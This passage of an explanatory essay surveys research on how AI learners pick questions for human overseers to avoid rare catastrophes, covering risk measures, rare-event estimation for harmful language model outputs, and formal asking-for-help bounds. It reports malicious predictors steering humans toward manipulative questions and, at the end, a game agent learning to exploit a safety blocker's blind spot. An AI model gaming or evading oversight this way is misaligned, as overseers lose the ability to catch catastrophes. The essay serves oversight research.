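| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss | 2,000 | 1% |
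| CVaR, worst 10% | 400 | 0.2% |
| Maximum regret | 200 | Anything above zero |

The estimated loss could be five times too high without changing the choice of question under expected loss, and 25 times too high under CVaR, so a rough guess is enough here. But estimates of rare disasters could easily be wrong by more than that, and comparisons between responses reveal little about how severe the worse one is.

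An overseer who narrows the tail to concentrate on catastrophes makes the result depend more on the probabilities, especially those that are hardest to estimate. *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* (2025) uses a bound on this sensitivity. If no loss exceeds U, and the learner's distribution of losses is off by at most e at any point, then CVaR over the worst share α is off by at most U × e / α. In the two-rule example U is 10.2, so an error of one percentage point can shift CVaR by about 1 over the worst 10% and by about 10 over the worst 1%. For example, if the chance of being wrong about B rises from zero to 1%, CVaR over the worst 1% rises from 0.2 to 10.1.

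Using people's choices to learn how large the losses are also introduces errors. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) compares two learners on simulated choices between uncertain outcomes. One assumes that people maximize expected value, and the other allows them to be sensitive to risk. When the simulated people were strongly sensitive to risk, the first learner kept choosing worse actions even as it got more data. It probably mistook their attitude to risk for a difference in how much they valued things. When the simulated people did maximize expected value, the first, simpler learner did better.

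A second objection is that these criteria can lead a learner to use all its questions on disasters that will never happen. Maximum regret is the most vulnerable to this objection because it gives a one-in-a-trillion hazard as much weight as a likely one. If someone listed 10,000 imaginary hazards as harmful as B, a learner with ten questions a day would ask about them for almost three years before it asked about A.

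Using probabilities reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a third rule also covers 0.1% of decisions, has a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, and would cause a loss of a trillion per error. Its expected loss per decision is 1, twice B's. Anyone can invent such a rule by raising the supposed loss faster than they lower the probability. VaR would ignore the rule, which is the only advantage of its blind spot. Capping the loss would also work, but a cap set too low would hide real catastrophes too.

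Planning only for the worst case can also make a system useless. Brown, Niekum and Petrik give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. They propose maximizing a weighted combination of expected return and CVaR, with the weight depending on the stakes. A robot vacuum can put more weight on expected return, and a car more on CVaR. They use this combination only to choose policies, but it could also rank questions. This would keep unlikely disasters from being the only thing that counts, though we would still have to guess how large the losses are.

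Some errors in the assumptions have little effect. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* tested the effect of assuming the wrong amount of noise in people's answers. Normalized worst-case regret changed by only 0.03 on average with fixed questions and hardly at all with adaptive ones. Those tests didn't vary how harmful mistakes were.

Estimating severity does involve guesswork, but so does the usual rule, which assumes that all losses are equal. That assumption is wrong by a factor of 10,000 in the two-rule example, so even a crude estimate of severity would be better.

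A learner that is confident and wrong poses a harder problem. If it were 99.99% sure of a mistaken view of rule B, it would ask about A whether it chose questions by expected loss or by CVaR over the worst 10%. Choosing by maximum regret would still lead it to ask about B, but only if the possibilities it considered included the hazard.

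## Finding rare failures and confident errors to ask about

The usual argument assumes that the learner's uncertainty shows where it errs. This fails for errors the learner makes with high confidence, which researchers call unknown unknowns to distinguish them from known unknowns, the errors it makes with low confidence.

### How a learner becomes confident and wrong

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Color separates the two groups perfectly, so the classifier may learn to use only color. If it does, it will label a white dog as a cat with high confidence, and uncertainty sampling will never pick that picture.

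Accurate confidence scores don't prevent this. Suppose a classifier labels 100,000 pictures with 99.9% confidence each and gets 100 of them wrong. Its average confidence exactly matches its accuracy, but those 100 mistakes could include every picture of a white dog.

### Paying people to find confident errors

In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) paid people to look for such errors. They tested two classifiers of the kind that keeps advertisements off web pages with hate speech or adult content. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech, so a classifier that is right about 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones would miss a hateful page about once in 20,000 pages. A reviewer checking pages at random would see about 1,000 wrongly blocked harmless pages for every miss. Usually nobody reports the misses either, whereas credit-card customers eventually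 report fraud.

The researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to submit pages that the classifier would get wrong. Trusted reviewers checked the submissions. Workers earned up to 50 cents per error, and the payment rose with the classifier's confidence. An earlier version paid for any error, and workers sent in harmless pages that the classifier had blocked, because those were easier to find. The final version had a separate task for finding objectionable pages that the classifier had passed.

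| Share of checked pages that were errors | Hate speech | Adult content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual check | 9% | 16% |
| Pages that workers submitted | 27% | Over 25% |

The usual check sampled equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence scores, which already finds more errors than random sampling. Most of the errors it found were near the classifier's decision boundary, but a quarter of the errors that workers found were pages the classifier had passed with 100% confidence.

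The percentages overstate the workers' efficiency because they leave out time spent searching, and because workers saw the classifier's verdict before submitting a page and could drop the pages it got right. The errors at 100% confidence are better evidence, because sampling more pages near 50% confidence would never have found them.

A model trained on some of the pages the workers found classified the rest well but did poorly on the errors from the usual check, and the reverse was also true. The workers had apparently found whole types of page that the classifier missed, so finding one confident error can help find others like it.

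### Searching groups of similar cases

Lakkaraju and colleagues automate this kind of search. They consider only predictions of a class where mistakes are costly, made with a confidence above 0.65. Their method then works as follows:

1. Divide the cases into groups with similar features and similar confidence.
2. Ask a person to label one random case from each group.
3. Score each group by the share of errors found in it so far, plus a bonus that is larger for groups with few labels.
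4. Ask about a random case from the group with the highest score, update the scores and repeat.

This is a bandit algorithm, which treats each group like a slot machine with an unknown payout. As a group runs out of cases, its older answers count for less.

On the cat and dog pictures, the method often asked about white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which were missing from the classifier's training data, and rarely about white cats, which were included. On a score that counts errors found minus labeling costs, the method did better than choosing at random or asking about the least confident of these predictions.

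An overseer would face much harder conditions. A confidence of 0.65 is not very high, and the researchers could label 20% of the cases, whereas an overseer who judges ten of 100,000 decisions a day labels 0.01%. With 1,000 groups, that overseer would need 100 days to see one case from each. Lakkaraju and colleagues also point out that the method would do no better than a blind search without features that distinguish the errors from other cases.

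The bandit also gets as much credit for a near-duplicate as for a new type of error. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, report that most of the first five errors an ideal version of it found in one set of pictures were cats with the same coat pattern near a cage. Their alternative gives each error credit for the cases that resemble it, so a second such cat adds little. On four datasets, it earned 24% to 46% more of this credit than the bandit, and 48% to 74% of what a similar search could earn with every error known in advance. The bandit did worse on this measure than even asking about the least confident predictions, though its designers built it for a different goal.

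Coverage is closer to what an overseer wants if one example is enough to fix a whole type of error. But under coverage, errors count most when they resemble many other cases, so a severe hazard that appears in one case in ten million would count for almost nothing. Weighting each case by the harm an error there would do could correct this, if someone can estimate that harm.

*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines the two kinds of search. The method learns readable rules that approximate the model's confident predictions, then challenges paid workers to write examples that contradict them.

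### Drawing more failures without distorting the count

A search for cases similar to known failures needs a first failure to start from. If failures occur once in 100,000 cases, labeling 500 random cases has a 0.5% chance of finding one. With a sampling method that finds one failure per 100 cases on average, the chance rises to 99.3%.

A sample with extra failures no longer shows how common failures are. Importance sampling corrects for this. Let p(x) be the probability of drawing case x in normal operation and q(x) its probability under the altered sampling, and let h(x) be 1 if the case is a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

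estimated failure rate = average of h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

If the altered sampling makes a case 1,000 times as likely to appear, that case counts for a thousandth as much. The estimate is unbiased (its average over many repetitions equals the true rate) as long as every possible failure can appear.

Unbiased estimates can still be misleading. Suppose 100 of a system's ten million decisions are failures, and an automated detector flags 8,000 decisions, including 80 of the failures. An overseer labels 400 flagged decisions and 100 unflagged ones.

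| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions | 8,000 | 9,992,000 |
| Failures | 80 | 20 |
| Labels | 400 | 100 |
| Decisions that each label represents | 20 | 99,920 |
| Failures expected among the labels | 4 | 0.0002 |

The overseer will typically find about four failures and estimate a total of about 80. About once in 5,000 repetitions, the overseer will find a failure that the detector missed, which will raise the estimate by almost 100,000. These rare overestimates bring the average estimate to exactly 100, but an overseer who does this only once will almost certainly miss the failures that the detector missed.

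The weights matter for estimating how often a system fails. An overseer who only wants examples to correct can ignore them.

### A guess about where catastrophes lie

Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, devised a scheme that uses importance sampling to choose between policies. The learner first tries several policies in an exploration phase, where catastrophes do no harm because they happen in a simulation or because overseers only judge the proposed actions. It then picks one policy for real use. The payoff of each trial is

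payoff = reward − C / τ

The reward is between 0 and b, C is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, and τ is the tolerated risk. If τ is one in a million, the penalty for a catastrophe is one million.

The learner must find a policy whose average payoff is within ε of the best. The error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so the standard guarantee requires a number of trials proportional to (R/ε)², where R = b + 1/τ is the payoff range. When the penalty is large, making it ten times larger therefore requires about 100 times as many trials.

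That guarantee overstates the difficulty because it depends only on the range of payoffs, not on how rare catastrophes are. A learner could instead run each policy about 1/(ετ) times and reject any that causes a catastrophe. The number of runs grows in proportion to the penalty rather than to its square, but it is still very large.

In Taylor's scheme, the learner draws additional situations from a guess about where each policy's catastrophes lie, and weights the penalties by importance sampling. It also caps each weighted penalty at a(b + ε), where a is the largest factor by which the guess may understate any dangerous situation's share of the risk.

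The cap is harmless if at least one policy never causes a catastrophe. A policy with an average penalty above b + ε still does worse than the safe policy after the cap. If a policy's average penalty is below b + ε, none of its weighted penalties reaches the cap, so its average payoff is unchanged.

The table compares the methods for b = 1, ε = 0.1 and τ = one in a million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

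| Method | Formula | Trials per policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sampling, standard guarantee | ((b + 1/τ) / ε)² | 100 trillion |
| Plain sampling that uses rarity | 1 / (ετ) | 10 million |
| Taylor's scheme, a = 100 | ((b + a(b + ε)) / ε)² | 1.2 million |
| Taylor's scheme, a = 10 | ((b + a(b + ε)) / ε)² | 14,400 |

The penalty does not appear in the formula for Taylor's scheme, so a more severe catastrophe takes no extra trials. The guarantee depends instead on the guess. With a = 10, if deleting data accounts for 5% of a policy's catastrophe risk, its probability under the guess must be at least 0.5%. Every dangerous situation, under every policy, must likewise have a probability of at least a tenth of its share of the risk. If a real danger has zero probability under the guess, the learner will never draw it and the guarantee fails.

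The scheme also assumes that the learner knows how often each situation occurs in real use, and that exploration is harmless, which would not be true if the system could act outside its simulation.

### Estimating rare outputs of language models

For a language model, a modified copy of the model can supply the guess. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful response to a particular prompt in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They first used 313 harmful requests to test how much a single response reveals. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave one response to each, always picking the most likely next word. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

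Drawing 10,000 responses per prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues build an unsafe version of the model. They average the model's internal activations over safe examples and over unsafe ones, then add a multiple of the difference to the activations as the model generates text. This makes harmful responses much more common, so they use importance sampling to correct the count. For example, if the original model would produce a response with a probability of one in a billion and the unsafe version with one in a million, the response counts as a thousandth of a failure. If the change is too strong, the unsafe version produces harmful responses that the original would almost never produce, so they tune the strength and can also mix in the original model's predictions.

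The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request in 25 ways. Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was below one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rewording. An overseer's judgment about one wording may therefore reveal little about another with the same meaning, which weakens the premise that a few answers generalize to similar cases.

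In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged. They start many responses at once, pause at intervals and group the partial responses, for instance by the model's internal activations. They then copy responses in small groups and drop responses from large ones until the groups are about the same size, keeping each group's total weight the same. Suppose 98 of 100 responses fall into one group and two into another, each response with a weight of 1%. After the adjustment, each group has 50 responses, weighted 1.96% each in the first group and 0.04% each in the second. The estimate is unbiased no matter how they form the groups.

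The savings depend heavily on the grouping. In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. Sampling with the best grouping was as precise as plain sampling with 2.2 times as many samples. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling.

Over 40 runs, the average estimates from the better groupings were 1% to 4% off, compared with 35% for Angell and colleagues' method. But individual runs varied so much that chance could explain this difference. Liu and colleagues' method has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. In a test on another prompt, they lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples. The error of the Angell method rose from 3% to 58% because its altered model had concentrated on stories above the old threshold. The error with one grouping by activations stayed below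 4%, so with this kind of grouping, overseers could revise their standards and keep using the samples they already have.

Both methods estimate the risk of a given prompt, so someone still has to choose the prompts. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) rank prompts for further testing in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*. They drew five responses to each of 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark, and then 150 new responses to each. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response doubled from 771 to 1,554. Five responses per prompt were enough to estimate the average but too few to reveal about half of the prompts that could fail.

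Using only the first round, Broadwater and Broadwater trained a model to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. The top 10% of the ranking contained 25.4% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7% for a second model, Gemma 3n E4B, compared with 10% for random choice. For Qwen, testing the top 493 prompts found 201 that could fail. Finding as many by random choice would have taken about 1,250 prompts, which means about 114,000 more responses. Ranking prompts by their similarity to known failures worked nearly as well. But about three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top 10%, and they warn that finding failures efficiently does not certify that a model is safe.

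Outsiders usually can't see a commercial model's internal activations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the probability of rare behavior from the model's responses alone. The method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, if one prompt in ten produces over 1,000 words, and one in ten of those produces over 2,000, then the probability of over 2,000 words is one in 100. The method produced estimates with as few as 200 evaluations, and the models tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

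However, Eshra and colleagues measured overlong and repetitive output rather than harm. Their prompts also come from random numbers rather than real users, so the probabilities don't describe normal use. The method also needs intermediate levels of severity, which some catastrophes may lack. For example, a command that deletes a database may look no more dangerous than similar commands until it runs.

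When a failure has a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, a search through possible inputs may find no examples and estimate the probability as exactly zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduces an estimator that avoids this by using the model's internal activations, and tests it on small models. The estimator often did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better. An overseer deciding where to look for catastrophes would probably prefer the older method, since an overestimate wastes some questions but an underestimate can leave a danger unnoticed.

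### Judging what the search finds

These methods require generating fewer responses, but a person or an automated judge still has to assess each one. Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 responses to each of the 313 requests, which means 313,000 judgments per model. They used an automated judge and list its errors as a limitation. They add that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause harm that the judge doesn't detect.

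Broadwater and Broadwater's automated judge agreed with a human on 80% of 200 responses. Even rare false alarms matter in this kind of search, because one flagged response makes the whole prompt count as a failure. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 1,000, about 14% of safe prompts would appear to fail at least once in 150 responses. The false-alarm rate must have been lower for Gemma, since only 3.8% of its prompts with no earlier failures failed later.

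An automated judge is most useful to an overseer after a search has made failures more common among the responses it checks. Suppose the judge catches 99% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. If one response in 100,000 is a failure, only about one flag in 1,000 is correct. If the search raises the failure rate to one in 100, half of the flags are correct. An overseer who is asked about ten flagged responses a day would then see about five real failures. People are also more likely to miss dangers they rarely see.

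Failures that the judge never flags won't reach the overseer this way, however many responses the computer generates. Random checks of unflagged responses reliably catch only common problems. For 100 checks to have a 95% chance of finding a type of failure, it must make up at least about 3% of those responses. This is a reason to use some of the query budget on people who search for failures, as the workers in *Beat the Machine* did. But those workers could recognize hate speech on sight, and a subtle flaw in a program is much harder to spot.

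The Alignment Research Center has proposed estimating risk without finding an input that causes a failure. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active one time in 100. If the features are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of catastrophe, which is too small to measure by sampling. In the center's experiments, such methods had not yet done better than importance sampling. They also require an automated detector for catastrophic actions, and the center's researchers do not yet know how to build one that is reliable enough.

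## How many questions avoiding catastrophe takes

The usual argument also depends on a few answers generalizing to the cases nobody asks about. Several theorists have worked out how many answers a learner needs if it must never make a serious mistake. Their results range from about ten in total to a fixed share of all decisions forever, depending on their assumptions.

### Christiano's problem

In Christiano's note on Arbital, a system predicts human answers to N = 100,000 questions a day, and a human answers one of them. A day is bad if even one prediction is unacceptable. The mix of questions stays the same from day to day, but the predictor's errors can be worst-case. The aim is to choose the human's question each day to keep the total number of bad days low.

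Christiano measures errors by log loss, the number of bits of surprise at the human's actual answer. The loss is 1 bit if the predictor gave that answer a probability of 1/2, and 10 bits if it gave it 1/1,024. Some loss is unavoidable because people aren't fully predictable, so he counts only the excess over a predictor that is good enough. He assumes that:

- a day goes well if the predictor's expected excess, added up over all of that day's questions, is less than 1 bit
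- the predictor learns from every answer it gets, so its total excess on the questions that humans answer never goes above R = 10 bits.

These assumptions limit the number of bad days even if the system picks the human's question at random. On a bad day the excess is at least 1 bit, spread over 100,000 questions, so a random question captures at least 1/100,000 of a bit on average. Since the total can't exceed 10 bits, there can be up to about 10 × 100,000 = 1,000,000 bad days (N × R), or more than 2,700 years of them.

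Christiano doubts that any strategy can guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days (more exactly, the smaller of N and 2^R = 1,024). Suppose the learner starts with 1,024 equally likely models of the human, one of which is right. Each of the others is wrong about exactly one question, a different one for each model. It takes 10 bits to single out one model from 1,024, so this learner satisfies the second assumption. But each answer rules out at most one wrong model, and the day's excess stays at 1 bit or more until the last wrong model is ruled out, so there could be 1,023 bad days. If the same questions came up every day, choosing questions at random would take about 750,000 days on average to rule out all the wrong models.

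On the first day, this learner assigns a probability of at least 99.9% to the right answer on every question. But if it samples its answers from those probabilities, it has a 63% chance of making at least one bad prediction that day.

### Asking where explicit models disagree

When the learner has an explicit list of models, it can keep to about 1,000 questions by always asking the one on which the remaining models disagree most. Each answer then rules out at least one model. If the remaining models agree about everything, the right model agrees too, so the learner avoids catastrophe that day.

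For example, suppose four models predict whether an overseer would approve each of four actions, and model 1 is right.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete temporary files | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Install an update | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Email a customer | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Delete old backups | No | No | No | Yes |

The models split evenly on the update, so the learner asks about it. The overseer says yes, which rules out models 3 and 4. The other two differ only on the email, and when the overseer says no to that, only model 1 is left. The learner now knows that it mustn't delete old backups, although it never asked about them. If it had asked about the backups first, the answer would have ruled out only model 4.

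If each answer rules out half of the remaining models, 10 answers are enough to find the right one among 1,024. If every wrong model makes a different mistake, the same rule for choosing questions may need 1,023 answers. An answer therefore generalizes well only when many wrong models share an error.

### When nobody can list the models

A large neural network doesn't contain a list of models to compare. An ensemble of networks is a rough substitute, but all its members may make the same mistake.

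Christiano considers using the predictor to find questions it will answer badly. If it finds one, the human's answer teaches it a lot. If it picks a question it answers well and misses one it would have answered badly, it still learns something about where its errors are, though possibly exponentially more slowly.

However, it is hard to tell when the predictor has answered badly. A loss of 1 bit is unavoidable if people are evenly split on a point of style, but a serious error if they all agree that old backups must stay. Only a comparison with the good-enough predictor would show the difference. Expected information gain can separate the two cases, but calculating it requires explicit beliefs about the possible models. Christiano found that none of the standard active learning ideas seemed to work in the worst case.

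He also describes a harder, tree-structured version, in which people answer large questions by splitting them into smaller ones. Someone estimating how many 100-bit primes there are might ask the system how many begin with 10 and how many begin with 11, then split each question again. Each string of up to 100 bits gives one possible question, for a total of about 2.5 × 10³⁰.

The system never has to answer most of these questions, but it has to predict what a person would conclude after hearing the answers. Suppose it would give an absurdly large number for primes beginning with 100100. If it can predict this, it will include that number in its prediction for 10010, and the error will spread upward until it makes the answer to the original question wrong, even though nobody ever asked about 100100. With this many questions, a limit proportional to N is useless, so Christiano would like one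 that doesn't depend on N.

### Asking only when a disagreement comes up

Searching for the most contentious question can be dangerous. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, a response to Christiano's problem, considers a set of predictors in which one is good and the rest may be malicious. A malicious predictor could deliberately disagree about a strange question, such as one that would manipulate whoever read it, so that the system asks the human that question.

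The proposed system instead takes questions in the order they come up. If the predictors that have done well so far roughly agree, it gives their shared answer. If they disagree significantly, it asks the human, uses the human's answer and updates each predictor's score. A malicious predictor can wait for a particular question to come up naturally, but it can't make the system ask a question the predictor invented.

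This scheme can prevent every bad day in the worst case above, but only if the human is available whenever a disagreement comes up. If all 1,023 contested questions arose on the first day, the human would have to answer each one that day, before the system acted on it. In Christiano's version, the same 1,023 answers would take almost three years, and every day until then could be bad.

The predictors might also disagree at a moment when stopping to ask is dangerous. The proposal's partial solution is to predict which questions will come up and ask the human about disagreements in advance. The search for these questions has to be fairly weak, so that malicious predictors can't use it to get strange questions to the human.

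*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced a formal framework for learners of this kind, in which the learner must either predict accurately or say "I don't know" and then receive the answer. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) compares this to giving mistakes an infinite penalty and abstentions a finite one. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) notes that if one of n models is always right, such a learner needs to abstain at most n − 1 times.

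Later versions of the framework permit a few mistakes, and permitting even one greatly reduces the number of questions. Suppose a learner with 1,024 models asks only when at least 32 of them disagree with the majority, and otherwise follows the majority. Each answer then removes at least 32 models, so the learner asks at most 31 times. If it follows the majority without asking and the majority is wrong, at most 31 models are left, and it needs up to 30 more answers to avoid a second mistake. As long as it finds out when it is wrong, it needs at most 61 answers instead of 1,023. Most of the 1,023 answers therefore serve to prevent a single mistake, but the overseer still has to give them if that mistake could be a catastrophe.

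Arbital's *Reliable prediction* points out that it is hard to prove that this approach works for anything more complicated than a small set of experts or a linear predictor.

### When people's answers vary

Ruling out models one by one also assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) allows for people whose answers vary. Its imitator keeps the models that are most probable given the answers so far. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to that action, and asks the human with the remaining probability.

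For example, suppose one plausible model predicts a 70% chance that the overseer would approve a refund, and another predicts 60%. The imitator approves the refund with 60% probability, refuses it with 30%, and asks the overseer with the remaining 10%. As long as the correct model is among those it keeps, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the overseer would. Cohen and colleagues prove that events that would be unlikely with the human in charge therefore remain unlikely, with a calculable limit on their probability, and that the imitator asks less and less over time.

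According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), an ordinary imitator avoids only what it has learned the human would never do, while a cautious one avoids anything the human might never do.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate their method with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million models of the agent's tastes. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,000 of which included a request, it asked the agent an average of about 487 questions, or 4% of requests. No client quit in any of 20 runs. An overseer in a small business could answer that share of requests, but at 100,000 decisions a day it would amount to 4,000 questions.

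The number of questions also depends on how plausible the correct model was at the start. In a discussion of Michael Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Christiano described N models facing N decisions. On each decision, one model disagrees with all the others. On one decision, the lone model is right and following the others would be catastrophic. The learner can't tell which one, so it has to ask about all N.

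Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, replied with a sketch of an algorithm that needs roughly

log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ questions

where δ is the lowest initial probability that the correct model could have and ε is the highest total probability that malicious models could have. The learner asks only when the malicious models could have changed the result of a vote weighted by probability. If ε is one in 1,000 and δ is one in a million, it needs about 10 + 1,000 questions.

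Christiano agreed that this settles the question for people whose answers never vary. Neither he nor Cohen had a way to measure ε/δ, but Christiano thought it might well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would mean about 10³⁰ questions. Cohen expected the ratio to be much smaller, because a malicious model has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it, which should make it more complicated than an honest one. Christiano replied that a model can be simpler than one of its own parts, for instance if it consists of instructions to run another program.

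### Why asking rarely can almost guarantee a catastrophe

Plaut and colleagues study an agent that doesn't need beliefs about a list of models. It makes T decisions and tries to maximize its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is the product of the chances at each decision. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own. The agent never finds out how risky its actions were, so it can learn only by asking the mentor what to do.

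Ordinary learning theory requires only that the average regret per decision approach zero. But an agent that adds a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe to each decision does very well on average and still has practically no chance of getting through 100 million decisions without one. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach zero as the number of decisions, T, grows.

One negative result is that, in general, an agent must query its mentor at a linear rate to avoid near-certain catastrophe. If the share of decisions it asks about falls toward zero, its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 100% on some problems, even though the mentor would never cause one.

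The proof constructs such a problem. Situations are points on a line divided into many equal sections. In each section, a coin flip determines which of two actions is completely safe, so an answer about one section reveals nothing about the others. The wrong action has no risk at the edges of a section and the most risk in the middle. Local generalization still holds because the risk changes only gradually along the line.

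Suppose an agent makes 100,000 decisions a day for 1,000 days, and an overseer answers ten questions a day. That is 100 million decisions and 10,000 answers. If the line from 0 to 1 is divided into a million sections, at least 990,000 of them never get an answer. The agent can only guess in those sections, so it is wrong there about half the time. If the constant in local generalization is 1, a wrong guess has, on average, a one in 4 million chance of causing a catastrophe. Over 100 million decisions, the agent's chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about four in a million.

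Making the sections narrower would help the agent, because the risk would have less room to rise between their edges. With one section for every decision, an agent that was always wrong would still have about a 78% chance of avoiding a catastrophe. The proof uses more sections than queries, but fewer sections than decisions. If the agent asks about a fixed share of decisions, the number of queries eventually exceeds any such number of sections, and the proof no longer works.

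### When asking rarely is enough

A million independent coin flips are an extreme case, because no rule connects the sections. Plaut and colleagues' positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. One measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of actions. For instance, the class of rules that refuse all payments above some limit has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule refuses a small payment and allows a larger one. In the coin-flip problem, the VC dimension equals the number of sections.

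If the VC dimension is finite and the situations aren't too concentrated in one place, the agent can use the following algorithm:

1. Give each candidate policy a weight. Ask the mentor about some decisions at random, and reduce the weights of the policies that disagree with the answers.
2. For each new decision, draw a policy at random according to the weights and see what action it proposes.
3. Find the most similar past situation in which the agent asked for help and the mentor took that action. If the new situation is too different from it, ask the mentor. Otherwise take the action.

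The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and asking for help in unfamiliar situations limits how much risk each mistake adds. The total regret is at most the product of these two limits. For example, 1,000 mistakes that each add a risk of at most one in 10 million raise the chance of catastrophe by at most one in 10,000. As T grows, the agent can use a stricter standard of similarity, so that the risk per mistake falls faster than the number of mistakes rises. Plaut and colleagues show that both the regret and the share of decisions the agent asks about approach zero. The same is true when an adversary picks the situations, if the class has finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

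The proof depends on local generalization. Without it, any departure from what the mentor would do might be catastrophic, so the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible even for some classes with a finite VC dimension.

The agent doesn't need to know how fast risk can change, but it needs a measure of distance that puts dangerous situations far from safe ones. This is hard to achieve for software that runs commands on a computer, where one character can decide whether a command empties a temporary folder or the whole disk. Angell and colleagues' tests likewise showed how much rewording alone can raise the risk of a harmful answer.

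### Mistakes that change what happens next

In the model above, Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with the mentor on the same series of situations. In reality, a bad decision can lead to situations the mentor would never have faced. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the agent's total reward, without resetting the agent, with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point.

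A problem called Heaven or Hell illustrates the difficulty. One action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. The agent has no way to tell which is which on its own, but it can find out by asking the mentor one question.

They prove that an algorithm much like the one above brings the agent's average reward close to the mentor's, while the share of decisions it asks about approaches zero. The guarantee against catastrophe holds for any assignment of risks that satisfies local generalization, so the proof can treat straying from the situations the mentor would have reached as the catastrophe. If the agent strays rarely enough, it earns nearly as much as the mentor.

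We can learn little from either result about how often the agent has to ask within a realistic time. The table gives the share of 100 million decisions that would go to the mentor, using the main term of each bound and ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Number of features describing a situation | *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* | *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* |
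| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 64% | 43% |
| 100 | 96% | 91% |

With ten features, the newer bound falls to one question per 10,000 decisions only after about 10⁸⁸ decisions, because the number of regions the mentor has to cover grows exponentially with the number of features. These are worst-case limits, so a real agent might need far fewer answers. The agent in the proof starts with no data, and Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial dataset could reduce the number of questions significantly. But they say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build.

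### Watching every action until a blocker takes over

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested a simpler arrangement in which human oversight comes only at the start of training. For about four and a half hours per game, two of the researchers watched, frame by frame, as software learned to play Atari games, and they blocked any action that was about to cause a catastrophe. They then trained a neural network, the blocker, to imitate their decisions, and it replaced them for the next 12 to 24 hours of the software's training.

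| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Catastrophes with the blocker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Dying on the first level | 1 per 10,000 frames |

Without oversight, the software caused over 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner it died about once every 200 frames, so the blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 50. The researchers chose catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment, which made them easier to block. They also set the blocker to stop any action that seemed even slightly suspicious, because a false alarm did less harm than a miss.

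An earlier blocker for Road Runner failed after 16 million frames. Dying at the right moment lets a player repeat part of the first level and score more points, so the agent could score more by dying in ways the blocker missed. It learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. This position looked different from the others, which is presumably why the blocker missed it. The person overseeing the agent had stopped watching long before. An agent that asked for help in unfamiliar situations might have asked about the corner.

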